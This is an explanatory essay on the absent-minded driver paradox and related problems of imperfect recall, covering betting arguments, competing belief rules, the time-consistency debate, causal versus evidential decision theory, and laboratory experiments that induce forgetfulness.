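The second pair works against a thirder. Before the experiment, she pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands heads. When she wakes, she pays $20 for a ticket worth $30 if it landed tails, but the bookmaker settles this bet only once, even if she accepts it twice.

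| Result of each bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer: bet before the experiment | −$15 | +$15 |
| Halfer: bets on waking | +$10 | −$20 |
| Halfer: total | −$5 | −$5 |
| Thirder: bet before the experiment | +$15 | −$15 |
| Thirder: bet on waking, settled once | −$20 | +$10 |
| Thirder: total | −$5 | −$5 |

A bet that the bookmaker settles once per experiment has clear terms and anybody could carry it out, though it may look contrived. The betting argument therefore shows only which beliefs give the right price for a bet that is offered and counted at every visit. It cannot show that the frequency rule is the only rational one.

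Thirders also have to accept startling beliefs. In a variant that Halpern describes, the coin lands heads with probability 0.99, but tails leads to 9,900 wakings. Beauty goes to sleep almost certain of heads. On waking, she is 99% sure of tails, although she knew all along that she would wake. This is the right price for bets at every waking, since nearly all her wakings follow tails, but it is harder to accept as an opinion about a single toss.

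### The forgetful passenger

A person's probabilities can change like this even if he makes no decisions about the journey. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) describe a passenger in a car that comes to two intersections he cannot tell apart and exits at each with probability 1/2. He wonders whether the car will reach the end of the road.

At the start, the answer is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. When he arrives at an intersection, the frequency rule gives probability 2/3 to the first and 1/3 to the second. From the first, the car still has to continue twice, and from the second only once. His probability of reaching the end is now

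2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

He has learned nothing, because he was certain from the start that he would come to an intersection.

To show that the change matters, Aumann and colleagues offer him a lottery ticket for $30, at the start and at each intersection. The ticket pays $100 if the car reaches the end. At the start, its expected value is $25, so he refuses it. At an intersection, its expected value to him is $33.33, so he buys it. But he knows at the start that he will soon reach the first intersection and buy a ticket there, which raises the question of why he doesn't buy one at the start.

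The ticket is a bad buy at the first intersection, exactly as it is at the start, with an expected loss of $5. At the second intersection, the car needs to continue only once more, so the ticket is worth $50 and he gains $20. He would like to buy only there, but he cannot tell the two apart, so he must either buy at both or at neither. If he buys at both, there are three possible results:

- The car takes the first exit, with probability 1/2. He has one worthless ticket and loses $30.
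- The car takes the second exit, with probability 1/4. He has two worthless tickets and loses $60.
- The car reaches the end, with probability 1/4. His two tickets pay $200 and he gains $140.

His expected gain is −15 − 15 + 35 = $5, so he should buy at the intersections. Buying a ticket at the start as well would lower that gain. With path-splitting beliefs, his probability would stay at 1/4, and if he judged each ticket on its own, he would refuse them all and miss the expected $5.

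The effect does not depend on the frequency rule counting some trips twice. Aumann and colleagues give a second example, without absent-mindedness, in which a passenger's probability is certain to rise from 1/3 to 1/2. We can get these numbers from three equally likely routes. One passes a bridge, one passes a tunnel, and the third passes the bridge and then the tunnel. The passenger recognises both landmarks but forgets having seen the bridge. When he sees the bridge, he can rule out the tunnel-only route, and the other two are equally likely. When he sees the tunnel, he can rule out the bridge-only route, and again the other two are equally likely. He is sure to see at least one landmark, so his probability for the third route is sure to rise to 1/2.

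No route passes the same landmark twice, so the frequency and path-splitting rules agree here, and both reduce to Bayes' rule. A person normally cannot be certain that his probability for something will rise, because his current probability should be the average of those he might hold later, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is. Halpern points out in discussing such principles that this reasoning requires the pieces of evidence to be mutually exclusive. Here they are not, because a passenger on the third route sees both the bridge and the tunnel. If he remembered the bridge on reaching the tunnel, he would be certain of the third route, and the averaging would work again.

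### What the plan is worth on the way

The driver's estimate of his own prospects rises in the same way. At the bar, the plan with p = 2/3 is worth 4/3. At the first intersection it is still worth 4/3, because the whole game lies ahead. At the second, he gets home with probability 1/3 and goes on to the motel with probability 2/3, so it is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. The frequency rule gives these intersections probabilities 3/5 and 2/5, so his expected payoff on reaching an intersection is

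3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 8/5.

Grove and Halpern (1997) presented this gap as a puzzle in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*. At the bar, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. Once he reaches an intersection, as he knew he would, he refuses that price.

We can see where the extra value comes from by following 900 trips with average results.

| Ending | Trips | Payoff per trip | Intersections reached |
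|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Home | 200 | 4 | 400 |
| Motel | 400 | 1 | 800 |

The total payoff is 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. To find the average at an intersection, we record each trip's payoff once for every intersection on it. Trips that end at home or at the motel then count twice and disasters count once, so the total is 400 × 4 + 800 × 1 = 2,400 over 1,500 intersections, or 8/5. The average is higher because of this double counting, although the payoff of each trip is unchanged.

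The driver can therefore go wrong if he uses 8/5 to judge offers to quit. Suppose that at every intersection somebody offers him 1.5 to give up the trip. If he always accepts, he sells at the first intersection and gets 1.5. If he always refuses because he values the trip at 8/5, he averages only 4/3. He can sell his trip only once, whereas the passenger can buy a ticket at every intersection and so needs a price per visit.

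Grove and Halpern argue that when a player is absent-minded, the expected value of a game in the middle of play is not well defined without further assumptions. Under one reasonable set of assumptions, the driver's valuation does not change. Other assumptions support 8/5, but in their view these also remove the appearance of paradox. The 900 trips support their argument, since both averages are correct, but one is taken over trips and the other over arrivals at an intersection.

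The path-splitting rule can keep the value at 4/3 only if the driver applies it to the coin as well as to his location. At p = 2/3, the rule assigns probability 2/3 to the first intersection. If he just weights the values above by his location probabilities, he gets 2/3 × 4/3 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/9, which is still more than 4/3. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, identified the missing step. Under path splitting, trips that end at the first exit contribute their full probability of 1/3 to the first intersection, while trips that go further contribute half of their probability of 2/3, which is also 1/3. So if the driver supposes that he is at the first intersection, he should think that he is equally likely to exit or continue, even though he knows that his coin makes continuing twice as likely as exiting. The trip is then worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1 from the first intersection, and 2/3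 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 overall.

Schwarz concludes that anyone applying decision theory to the driver should be a halfer. But the driver must then doubt the known odds of a coin that he has not yet tossed. Halpern partly defends halfers by distinguishing between supposing that you are at the first intersection and being told so. A driver who might be told can return to the coin's true odds when he is told.

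Thirders depart from the known odds elsewhere. Before asking where he is, a driver with frequency beliefs can ask how likely this trip is to get past the first exit. At the bar he said 2/3, the chance set by the coin. At an intersection he says 4/5, because 1,200 of the 1,500 arrivals belong to trips that get past the first exit. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, found that the solution to the driver's problem depends both on the choice between halfing and thirding and on whether he treats his choice at this intersection as evidence about what he does at the other one.

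## Whether the driver should change his plan at an intersection

The driver expects to do better when he is on the road than he did at the bar, but this is harmless if he still wants to follow his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that he will want to change it. In their simplest version he has no coin, so his best plan is never to exit, for a payoff of 1. At an intersection, he knows he has been following this plan, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at the first or the second. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first or 4 at the second, an average of 2. If he drives on, he gets 1. He would therefore rather exit, although his preferences have not changed and he always knew he would come to an intersection.

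He cannot settle on exiting either. A driver who exits whenever he sees an intersection never gets past the first one. If he believes he is such a driver, he must be at the first intersection, where exiting leads to disaster. So he should continue, and the reasoning starts again.

Piccione and Rubinstein see two principles in conflict. One is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not review it until his information or preferences change. The other is that he should always do what has the highest expected payoff given his current beliefs. With perfect recall, the two principles lead to the same choices.

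### The argument for a new plan

A coin does not remove the problem. When the driver can randomise, the argument has three premises:

- His beliefs about where he is follow the frequency rule, applied to the plan he has used so far.
- He chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff given these beliefs.
- What he chooses now will apply at this intersection and at any later one.

Suppose his old plan was to continue with probability q, and he is considering a new probability p. At the first intersection the whole game lies ahead, so the new plan is worth 4p − 3p². At the second he gets home with probability 1 − p and reaches the motel with probability p, so it is worth 4 − 3p. The frequency rule gives the two intersections probabilities 1/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q). His expected payoff is therefore

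[4p − 3p² + q(4 − 3p)]/(1 + q),

which is highest at p = (4 − 3q)/6.

A driver who left the bar with the best plan, q = 2/3, would now rather continue with probability 1/3. The change appears to raise his expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5. But if he had set out with q = 1/3, he would want to change to 1/2. The only plan he never wants to change satisfies q = (4 − 3q)/6, so q = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only time-consistent strategy. (They usually state it as exiting with probability 5/9. Their later reply to critics once prints 5/9 as the probability of continuing, which is a slip.)

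When the driver plans at the bar, continuing with probability 4/9 has an expected payoff of 4 × 4/9 − 3 × (4/9)² = 32/27, or about 1.19. The best plan has an expected payoff of 4/3, or about 1.33, so the driver expects less from the plan he would never be tempted to change.

He loses more if he sets out with the best plan and then changes it at an intersection. He switches to continuing with probability 1/3 at the first intersection he meets, which is always the first on the road, so he never uses his original plan. He averages 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, the same as if he had driven straight to the motel. His estimate of 9/5 was wrong because it gave probability 2/5 to having passed the first intersection under the old plan, which never happens if he changes plans whenever he sees an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that a driver who knows he may revise his plan again would be naive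 to count on the new one.

The difficulty remains with path-splitting beliefs, though the numbers change. If the driver uses them in the same calculation, the only stable plan is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 5/4. He would keep the best plan after this kind of calculation only if he were certain that he was at the first intersection.

A player can have a reason to change her plan even when the best plan doesn't require randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a game in which the player goes left or right at two points that she cannot tell apart, and then makes a final choice. Going left every time pays 1. Going left, then right, then right pays 3, and everything else pays nothing. Even if she can randomise, her best plan is to go left every time. But when she reaches one of the two identical points, she thinks she is equally likely to be at either, so she expects 1.5 from going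 right from then on, compared with 1 from keeping to her plan.

### Letting beliefs change with the plan

The calculation that led to 4/9 keeps the driver's beliefs fixed while he compares new plans. He might object that he reasons the same way at every intersection, so whatever p he settles on now is also the p he used before. His probability of being at the first intersection is then 1/(1 + p), which changes as he considers different values of p. The quantity to maximise becomes

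[4p − 3p² + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

Its highest point is at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53.

Milano and Perea (2024) defend this answer in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. They list six possibilities, pairing each of the three places where the trip can end with an earlier and a later time. When the driver sees an intersection, he can rule out one of them, that it is the later time and he has already turned off into the disastrous area. On their account he has learned something, so he can change his plan without being inconsistent. They also prove that he must update in this way to be safe from a bookmaker who offers one bet at the start and another at every intersection.

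That second bet counts once per visit, so it rewards beliefs that count visits, but the driver's payoff counts once per trip. One of the first comments on *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a 2009 post by Wei Dai on the forum LessWrong, derived 0.53 and explained that the formula is wrong because it counts a trip twice if the trip reaches both intersections. Compared with the best plan, continuing with probability 0.53 raises the average payoff per intersection from 1.60 to 1.67 but lowers the average per trip from 1.33 to 1.28.

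Milano and Perea also ask what the driver should do if he could bind himself at the bar. They conclude that it would not be rational to commit to either 2/3 or 0.53, because he would regret 2/3 on the road and 0.53 is not the best choice at the bar. This seems too even-handed, because his preferences are the same in both places and, over many trips, a driver bound to 2/3 ends up with more than one bound to 0.53.

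They offer another model in which the conflict disappears. At each exit the driver may, at random, be absent-minded and go past without noticing it. If he plans to leave at any exit he notices, he gets home when he misses only the first and reaches the motel when he misses both. If these have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, leaving is worth 4 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.3 at the start, and continuing is worth 1. When he notices an exit, he learns only that he will not miss both, so leaving is worth 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33, and continuing is still worth 1. Whatever the probabilities, the plan that is better at the start is still better when he notices an exit. But this driver faces different decisions from the one in the original story, who sees both exits and has to choose at each.

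### Controlling one intersection at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They reject the premise that the driver can choose what he will do at a later intersection. He can choose only his action at the intersection where he is, and must take his behaviour at the other one as given. He also knows that he will reason the same way at both.

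Suppose he continues with probability p here and with probability q at the other intersection. If he is at the first, he expects p(4 − 3q). If he is at the second, he expects 4 − 3p. Weighting these by the frequency rule gives

(4p + 4q − 6pq)/(1 + q).

His expected payoff changes with p at the rate (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). If q is below 2/3, he should continue with certainty, and if q is above 2/3, he should exit with certainty. Either choice would make him behave differently at the two intersections. He is indifferent only at q = 2/3, where his expected payoff is 8/5 whatever he does, so the best plan is the only stable one.

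At the bar, the value of a plan changes at the rate 4 − 6q, which is the same expression without the positive divisor 1 + q. The expressions match because a small change to the plan affects the trip once at each intersection the driver reaches, and the frequency rule weights the effect at each intersection by how often he gets there. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in their original article that every optimal plan in any one-player game passes this test. They called it the modified multiself approach, since it treats the driver at each intersection as a separate self, and they credited discussions with Aumann and the economist Roger Myerson. Aumann and colleagues call a plan that passes the test "action-optimal". The result requires information sets that divide up the decision points without overlapping. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* gives a counterexample for players whose information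 lacks this structure.

The test also applies to the player who must choose left or right three times. If she goes right at one point but leaves her final choice unchanged, she gets nothing, so she keeps to her plan.

Assuming that the driver controls only the present intersection does not help if he cannot randomize. Exiting now is still worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, because exiting ends the trip and leaves nothing further to control. No pure plan is stable. This matters for Piccione and Rubinstein, who think the paradox is strongest in the pure version.

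Their main reply, though, is that Aumann and colleagues present a plausible assumption as the only possible one. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would persuade the driver that changing his mind here is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. Milano and Perea have a similar worry. The two selves are the same person at different times, with the same abilities, so if one reasons his way to a new plan, the other probably will too.

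### Two agents on one road

The economist Itzhak Gilboa, writing in the same 1997 journal symposium, removed the single driver altogether. In his version two agents share the driver's payoffs, and chance decides which of them will act at the first intersection. Neither ever acts twice, so neither is absent-minded. If one continues with probability p and the other with probability q, the first agent's expected payoff is

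1/2 × p(4 − 3q) + 1/2 × q(4 − 3p) = (4p + 4q − 6pq)/2.

Apart from the divisor, this is the formula for a driver who controls one intersection. Lipman (1997) observed in *More Absentmindedness* that Gilboa made essentially the same argument as Aumann and colleagues. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each again continues with probability 2/3.

Lipman added that Gilboa's version resolves Grove and Halpern's puzzle about the trip's rising value. Before the trip, each agent expects 4/3. He may never have to act, because the other agent may go first and turn off into the disastrous area, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. An agent who finds himself at an intersection can rule this out, so his expected payoff rises to (4/3)/(5/6) = 8/5. Reaching an intersection is therefore good news for an agent, but not for the single driver, who was certain to reach one.

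Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anybody would see the problem as Gilboa does, with two selves equally likely to go first. They also point out that his game has a second kind of equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues goes first, and the other then exits and gets home, so the average payoff is 2. The driver cannot achieve this, because he cannot give different instructions to two selves he can't tell apart.

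Under Battigalli's weaker test, a player must keep to the old plan at later information sets which that plan reaches, but can change it at others, so he has partial control of the future. The plan reaches the driver's only information set, so under this test he controls just one intersection, and the best plan is stable.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept Battigalli's limit for a team whose members cannot communicate, but they distinguish between passing on information and passing on an order. An officer who can see the enemy may be unable to describe its position to the artillery but still able to send the message "open fire". Similarly, a person may forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion she drew from it. The objection is fair, but allowing such a message changes the game, because it gives the player a means of communication that the tree does not show.

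### What a new plan would reveal

Halpern (1997), in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*, proposed that a player who reviews his strategy should assume he is doing so for the first time. The driver then assumes he is at the first intersection, where the whole game is still ahead of him, so he sees no reason to depart from 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to justify. A driver who wants to change his plan might infer that this is his first chance, since he would have changed it at any earlier intersection. But if he looks at his plan and decides to keep it, he might have done the same at an earlier intersection, so he cannot rule out being at the second.

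Halpern also questioned whether a player can switch strategies without gaining information that he isn't supposed to have in the game. Halpern and Pass (2022) repeat in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* that if a player always knows which strategy he is using and can change it, his information sets no longer describe what he knows. Suppose the driver leaves the bar with p = 2/3 and changes to p = 1/3 at the first intersection. When he reaches the second, he sees that his plan is 1/3. He can then work out that he has already passed an intersection, which the rules don't allow him to remember, so he should exit.

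This is a serious problem for the premise that he can choose for later intersections, but Piccione and Rubinstein describe a device that avoids it. A computer program works out the driver's plan and prompts him at each intersection to type Y or N. If he types Y, the program carries out the plan. If he types N, another program takes over and continues with a fixed probability p* at this intersection and any later one, without prompting him again. He can therefore control his later behaviour without having to remember the change.

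Suppose the program recommends 2/3 and he believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection. By the formula above, N then looks better for every p* between 0 and 2/3. He would always type Y only if the program recommended 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein add that they could easily find another test that 4/9 would fail.

The device shows that a driver could control both intersections at once, but it does not make N good advice. He faces the same question with the same beliefs at the first intersection, so he gives the same answer there. If p* is 1/3, he averages 1 if he is disposed to type N and 4/3 if he is disposed to type Y. N looks attractive only because he assumes that he typed Y earlier, in a situation he cannot distinguish from this one.

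Much of the symposium assumed that there is one correct way to model how a forgetful player sees his situation. Lipman objected to this, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree with him that several analyses of the driver are reasonable. This seems right about what the driver controls, since the tree does not show whether he has a program of this kind. It is less convincing as a defence of 4/9, because Piccione and Rubinstein themselves write that commitment to the best initial plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

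### Stable plans that are bad

A driver who controls only one intersection can get stuck with a poor plan. Suppose that, on the same road, the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0, and passing both is worth 2. The best plan is to always continue, which yields 2. But a driver who plans to always exit never reaches the second intersection, so he knows he is at the first. If he continued, he would expect to exit at the second and get 0, so he exits and gets 1. His plan is stable, although he gets only half of what he could have.

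The full calculation does worse, because it also makes the worst plan stable. If the driver continues with probability p at this intersection and q at the other, his expected payoff is (1 − p + 4pq)/(1 + q). When q = 1/4, this payoff is the same for every p, so he has no reason to abandon a plan of continuing with probability 1/4 at both intersections. The value of that plan at the bar is 1 − 1/4 + 2 × (1/4)² = 0.875, the lowest of any plan. Small changes to a plan make almost no difference at a minimum, just as at a maximum, and a driver who can change his choice at only one intersection is in effect testing small changes.

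A driver who has always exited is sure that he is at the first intersection. If he could choose for both intersections, he would switch to always continuing and get 2. The premise that he can choose for both gives the right answer here, but the wrong one when the payoffs are 0, 4 and 1.

Aumann and colleagues reply that because the driver is absent-minded, he can coordinate his two choices only at the planning stage. He chooses the best plan at the bar, and action-optimality then guarantees that he won't want to abandon it. On this reading, the action-optimality test never had to find the plan. But if the driver has to choose his plan at the bar anyway, it is less clear why he needs the test at all.

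### Choosing a policy

Wei Dai makes this complaint in a post responding to Aumann and colleagues' article of the same name. Dai asks why they did not simply tell the driver to carry out the plan he made at the bar, either by remembering it or by working it out again at each intersection. Action-optimality is more complicated than this. Several plans may be action-optimal when only one is best, and none is if the driver has no coin.

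Dai's alternative is updateless decision theory, in which a person chooses the policy that would have been best from the start and then follows it. Dai writes the trip as a short computer program that calls the driver's decision procedure up to twice, each time with a fresh random input. The payoff is 0 if the first call returns "exit", 4 if only the second does, and 1 if neither does. The average payoff is highest when the procedure returns "exit" for a third of the possible inputs, and the driver reaches this answer without asking which intersection he is at.

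Dai conceded in the comments that this was unsatisfying as an account of belief, since the probability of being at the first intersection should matter somewhere. But it doesn't have to matter for decisions, even when someone offers bets on the road. The forgetful passenger can work out that buying a ticket at every intersection earns $5 a trip without estimating where he is.

The harder objection is that a policy sometimes requires an act that looks worse at the time. The driver without a coin must continue even though he believes that exiting is worth 2. But no driver who acts the same way at both intersections can get an expected payoff of 2. He can get the 4 at the second intersection only if he continued at the first, and a policy of exiting earns 0. The value of 2 assumes that he exits now but continues at the other intersection, and the absent-minded driver cannot make that exception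 because he cannot tell the two intersections apart.

Piccione and Rubinstein mention a theoretical reason for setting the figure aside. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of expected utility, a state of the world does not depend on what the person does. "Being at the second intersection" does, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first. They suggest that one way out of the paradox is to stop maximising expected payoffs over states that depend on the driver's own actions. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, also concludes that the driver has no good reason to abandon his plan. The driver's evaluation of the plan changes on the road, but he only appears to be in danger of acting inconsistently. As Milano and Perea report the argument, the driver realises at an intersection that he may be too late to carry out his strategy in full, so he is no longer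 evaluating the same thing.

Economists have begun to use the policy view in games with several players. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), one player makes a series of offers and the other cannot keep track of them. The forgetful player commits at the start to a single probability of accepting the offer that favours the proposer. She faces the driver's problem, except that the proposer's random choice of offers determines the payoffs.

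### Causal and evidential drivers

Philosophers have two main theories of how to evaluate an act. Causal decision theory considers only what the act would cause, while evidential decision theory considers what one should expect on learning that one had performed it. They disagree about the driver because his choice at one intersection is excellent evidence about his choice at the other, but need not cause it. According to LessWrong's entry on the *absent minded driver dilemma*, most problems of this sort require an outsider who predicts what people will do, but this one requires only that the driver have a poor memory.

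The evidential driver has no trouble without a coin. If he exits, he should conclude that he always exits and is therefore at the first intersection, so he expects 0. If he continues, he expects 1. The causal driver goes round in circles, since each option looks worse the more confident he is that he will choose it. Schwarz examined both theories with both belief rules. When the driver does have a coin, the formulas lead to the following stable or best plans:

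| | Frequency beliefs | Path-splitting beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: the other intersection stays fixed | p = 2/3, worth 4/3 | p ≈ 0.74, worth about 1.32 |
| Evidential: the other intersection changes too | p ≈ 0.53, worth about 1.28 | p = 2/3, worth 4/3 |

Two combinations of decision theory and beliefs lead the driver to the best plan. A causal driver considers only the effect of his choice at one intersection, so he needs frequency beliefs, which count every visit. An evidential driver already considers the whole trip, so he needs path-splitting beliefs, which count each trip once. An evidential driver with frequency beliefs counts the second intersection twice, and a causal driver with path-splitting beliefs gives it too little weight. The 4/9 plan follows from neither theory, because its driver thinks his choice determines what he does later but reveals nothing about what he did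 before.

Tewolde and colleagues use the same two pairings as solution concepts for one-player games in general. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* examines attempts to settle the Sleeping Beauty debate by asking which beliefs lead to sensible decisions. The pairings in the driver's case suggest that we can only test a belief rule this way together with a decision theory.

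The successful pairings are not equally reliable. A causal driver with frequency beliefs accepts any plan that no small change would improve, even a bad one. The faster algorithms in the 2026 tests by Tewolde and colleagues search for plans that meet this condition. An evidential driver compares whole plans, so with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2 he sees that always continuing is better than always exiting. Berker and colleagues note that evidential equilibria are fully optimal for a lone player with one information set. With several sets they may not be. In the left-right game, for example, a player can stick with going left twice even though another plan is better.

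Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the causal pairing to people who are not forgetful. They start with Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take either a closed box or both the closed box and another containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted that she would take only that one. Under causal decision theory, she should take both, since the money is already there or not, but people who do this usually get only $1,000.

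But the predictor may have made his prediction by simulating her, in which case she can't be sure she isn't the simulation. If she gives this probability 1/2, taking only the closed box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both, even on causal grounds. Like the driver, she is making one decision that may take effect in either of two places.

Cooper and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can make the best policy acceptable to a causal reasoner whenever the behaviour of others depends smoothly on her own. If their behaviour can jump, in some cases no reasonable beliefs make it acceptable. Bad policies may also be acceptable, as they may for the driver. In one of their examples, Dorothea must decide whether to testify against her twin, Theodora, who faces the same choice twice under a drug that stops her remembering the first time. Dorothea expects Theodora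 to behave much as she does. She can model her twin as running three simulations of her at each waking and usually following the majority, so by the frequency rule the probability that she is a simulation herself is 6/7. Three policies are then stable: never cooperating, cooperating with probability 0.36, and cooperating with probability 0.88. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy she has, and 0.36 is the worst.

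## Creating absent-mindedness in experiments, teams and programs

The arguments about the driver assume that he cannot tell the two intersections apart. It is hard to put a real person in that position, because she will usually remember whether she has already passed an exit. Even if she forgets, she may be able to work it out from the time.

Suppose the first exit is ten minutes from the bar and the second is twenty. A driver forgets each intersection as soon as he has passed it, but he has a watch and knows when he left. He can continue at any intersection he meets in the first fifteen minutes and exit at any he meets later. He then always gets home and receives 4, compared with an expected 4/3 under the best plan without a watch.

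A less reliable clue would also help. If unpredictable traffic makes him misjudge his location one time in ten at each intersection, he gets home with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and reaches the motel with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so his expected payoff is 4 × 0.81 + 0.09 = 3.33.

Piccione and Rubinstein's ban on external devices also rules out watches, so anyone who sets up the game must keep the player from knowing the time as well as from remembering earlier decisions.

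Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) mention a similar case from everyday life in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*. Two of their mothers take a blood pressure pill every day and often cannot remember whether they have taken that day's pill. A pillbox with a compartment for each day would solve the problem, but the absent-minded driver is not allowed such a device.

### Two people in place of one

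Huck and Müller argued in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab* (2000) that economists' standard methods cannot make subjects absent-minded. They instead tested the version of the problem Gilboa proposed in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), where two agents share the driver's payoffs and each acts at only one intersection.

Deck and Sarangi (2006) describe the design in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*. Chance assigned one member of each pair to the first exit and the other to the second. Both had to decide without knowing which exit was theirs or whether their partner had already chosen.

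Subjects whose partners kept changing at random played close to the equilibrium that matches the driver's best plan. Fixed pairs who played together repeatedly learned to divide the roles, so that one exited and the other continued.

None of these subjects was absent-minded, since each made one decision per round and knew it. The results with changing partners support Gilboa's equilibrium as a prediction about pairs of strangers, but they don't show what one forgetful person would do. The fixed pairs could divide the roles only because they were two people who remembered earlier rounds.

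Deck and Sarangi add that a subject in a pair also risks somebody else's money. They cite evidence that people like to give others the chance to decide, which would make subjects exit less often than they would alone.

### Overloading people's memory

In *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab* (2009), Deck and Sarangi tried to make people forget by dividing their attention, since people remember less of what they see when they are distracted by something else. Their subjects were 54 University of Arkansas students, who used handheld computers in busy places such as the student union.

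Each student saw 30 screens, for five seconds each. A screen showed a map of a road, with payoffs for two exits and for the end, and the student chose to exit or stay on the road. In the same five seconds she could also earn 10 cents by matching a letter. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, but never on consecutive screens. Her choice the first time a map appeared applied to the first exit, and her choice the second time applied to the second exit. All payoffs were between $1 and $5. One map paid $1, $5 and $2, which are the driver's payoffs with one added to each.

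The students then took a memory test that paid 25 cents for each correct answer. Excluding questions about maps from the first and last screens, they averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, when guessing would give 7. They recognised 63% of the old maps but also thought they had seen 55% of the new ones. The test may understate what they remembered during the driving task, because they took it after all 30 screens, when the maps had more time to blur together. Deck and Sarangi think it more likely overstates their memory, since the students had by then seen every old map twice.

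Finally, the students planned routes for a car that could not keep track of exits. For each of four maps, they gave it a single instruction, "exit" or "stay", to follow at both exits. On the map that paid $1, $5 and $2, the best instruction is "stay", which pays $2. On the earlier screens, 65% of students had taken the first exit on this map, and only 22% had stayed to the end. Those choices yield an average of about $1.76. More than half of the students had taken the first exit themselves but then told the car to stay.

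Levati and colleagues object that this comparison mixes two kinds of strategy. A student could make a new random choice on each screen, but the car did the same thing at both exits. If she stayed with probability 2/3 on each screen, she would be following the driver's best plan but not the best instruction for the car. The objection is right, but it does not explain why so many students exited, since only a third would have taken the first exit under that plan.

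Students' choices on two other maps suggest that they had further reasons to exit. One map paid $1, $4 and $3, and the other paid a dollar more at each place. On both, the best plan is always to stay, and a driver who reconsiders at an intersection has no reason to change it. Yet only 43% of students stayed at both exits on the first map, and 18% did on the second. Deck and Sarangi suggest that some students may have wrongly believed they had seen a map before, but note that this should have affected choices on both maps. Whatever caused the extra exits on these maps may also have caused some of the exits on the driver's map.

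### Comparing plans with choices

Levati and colleagues adapted this design for 144 students in Jena, Germany, and let them randomise at both the planning and action stages. Subjects filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew one ball at each intersection. At the planning stage, they filled one urn per map, which was used at both intersections. At the action stage, each map appeared twice, and they filled a new urn each time.

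The action stage had no time limit. Subjects instead had to cope with 72 maps over 144 screens, many of which differed only in their background colour. In ten sets of payoffs, the second exit had the best outcome. One of these sets was 0, 40 and 10, ten times the driver's payoffs. Ten units were worth €0.07, and subjects earned €35.40 on average for about two hours.

The experiment had four groups of 36 subjects. In two of them, a subject's first urn for a map always applied to the first intersection, so only her poor memory kept her from knowing where she was. In the other two, the computer decided at random which urn applied to which intersection, so she could not have known where she was even if she had recognised the map. One group of each kind also guessed which intersection they were at and bet on the answer.

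Every map came up twice, even if the subject chose to exit the first time. On the driver's road, exiting at the first intersection means never reaching the second. Whatever her plan, the subject should think she is equally likely to be at either appearance of the map, so the frequency and path-splitting rules agree. But the argument for changing the plan still works, because her second choice has no effect if she chose to exit the first time. With the driver's payoffs, somebody who planned to continue with probability 2/3 would again be tempted to switch to 1/3.

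The table shows the average probability of continuing with these payoffs. The best plan is 67%.

| Group | Planning stage | Action stage |
|---|---|---|
| Memory load | 77% | 53% |
| Memory load, with guesses | 78% | 44% |
| Random order | 80% | 76% |
| Random order, with guesses | 74% | 69% |

The average was lower at the action stage in all four groups and for all ten sets of payoffs. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in 37 of these 40 comparisons.

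The direction of the gap fits Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis, but its size often does not. Given their plans, the subjects in the random-order groups should have wanted to continue with a probability below 30%. They chose 76% and 69%, which was closer to the best plan than their own plans were. All subjects planned before they acted, so a general drift towards exiting as the session went on could explain part of the gap.

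The subjects in the memory-load groups seem to have been almost completely absent-minded. Levati and colleagues estimate that these subjects could recall a map's earlier appearance only about 2–3% of the time. They also felt unsure. Those who placed bets chose the safest one 85% of the time, compared with 81% in the random-order group, where guessing right was a matter of luck.

However, these subjects had a rough clock. A map on a late screen was more likely to be appearing for the second time, so they had reason to exit more as the session went on. In the memory-load group that made guesses, the probability of continuing fell by about 0.11 percentage points per screen, or 16 points over the whole stage. Some of this drop may be due to tiredness, because the probability also fell by 0.09 points per screen in one of the random-order groups, where the screen number gave no clue.

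Levati and colleagues suggest that absent-minded people sometimes act as if they knew where they were. In the random-order group that made guesses, subjects with the driver's payoffs continued with probability 75% when they guessed the first intersection and 59% when they guessed the second. But their guesses were no more accurate than a coin toss, so they had no reason to act on them.

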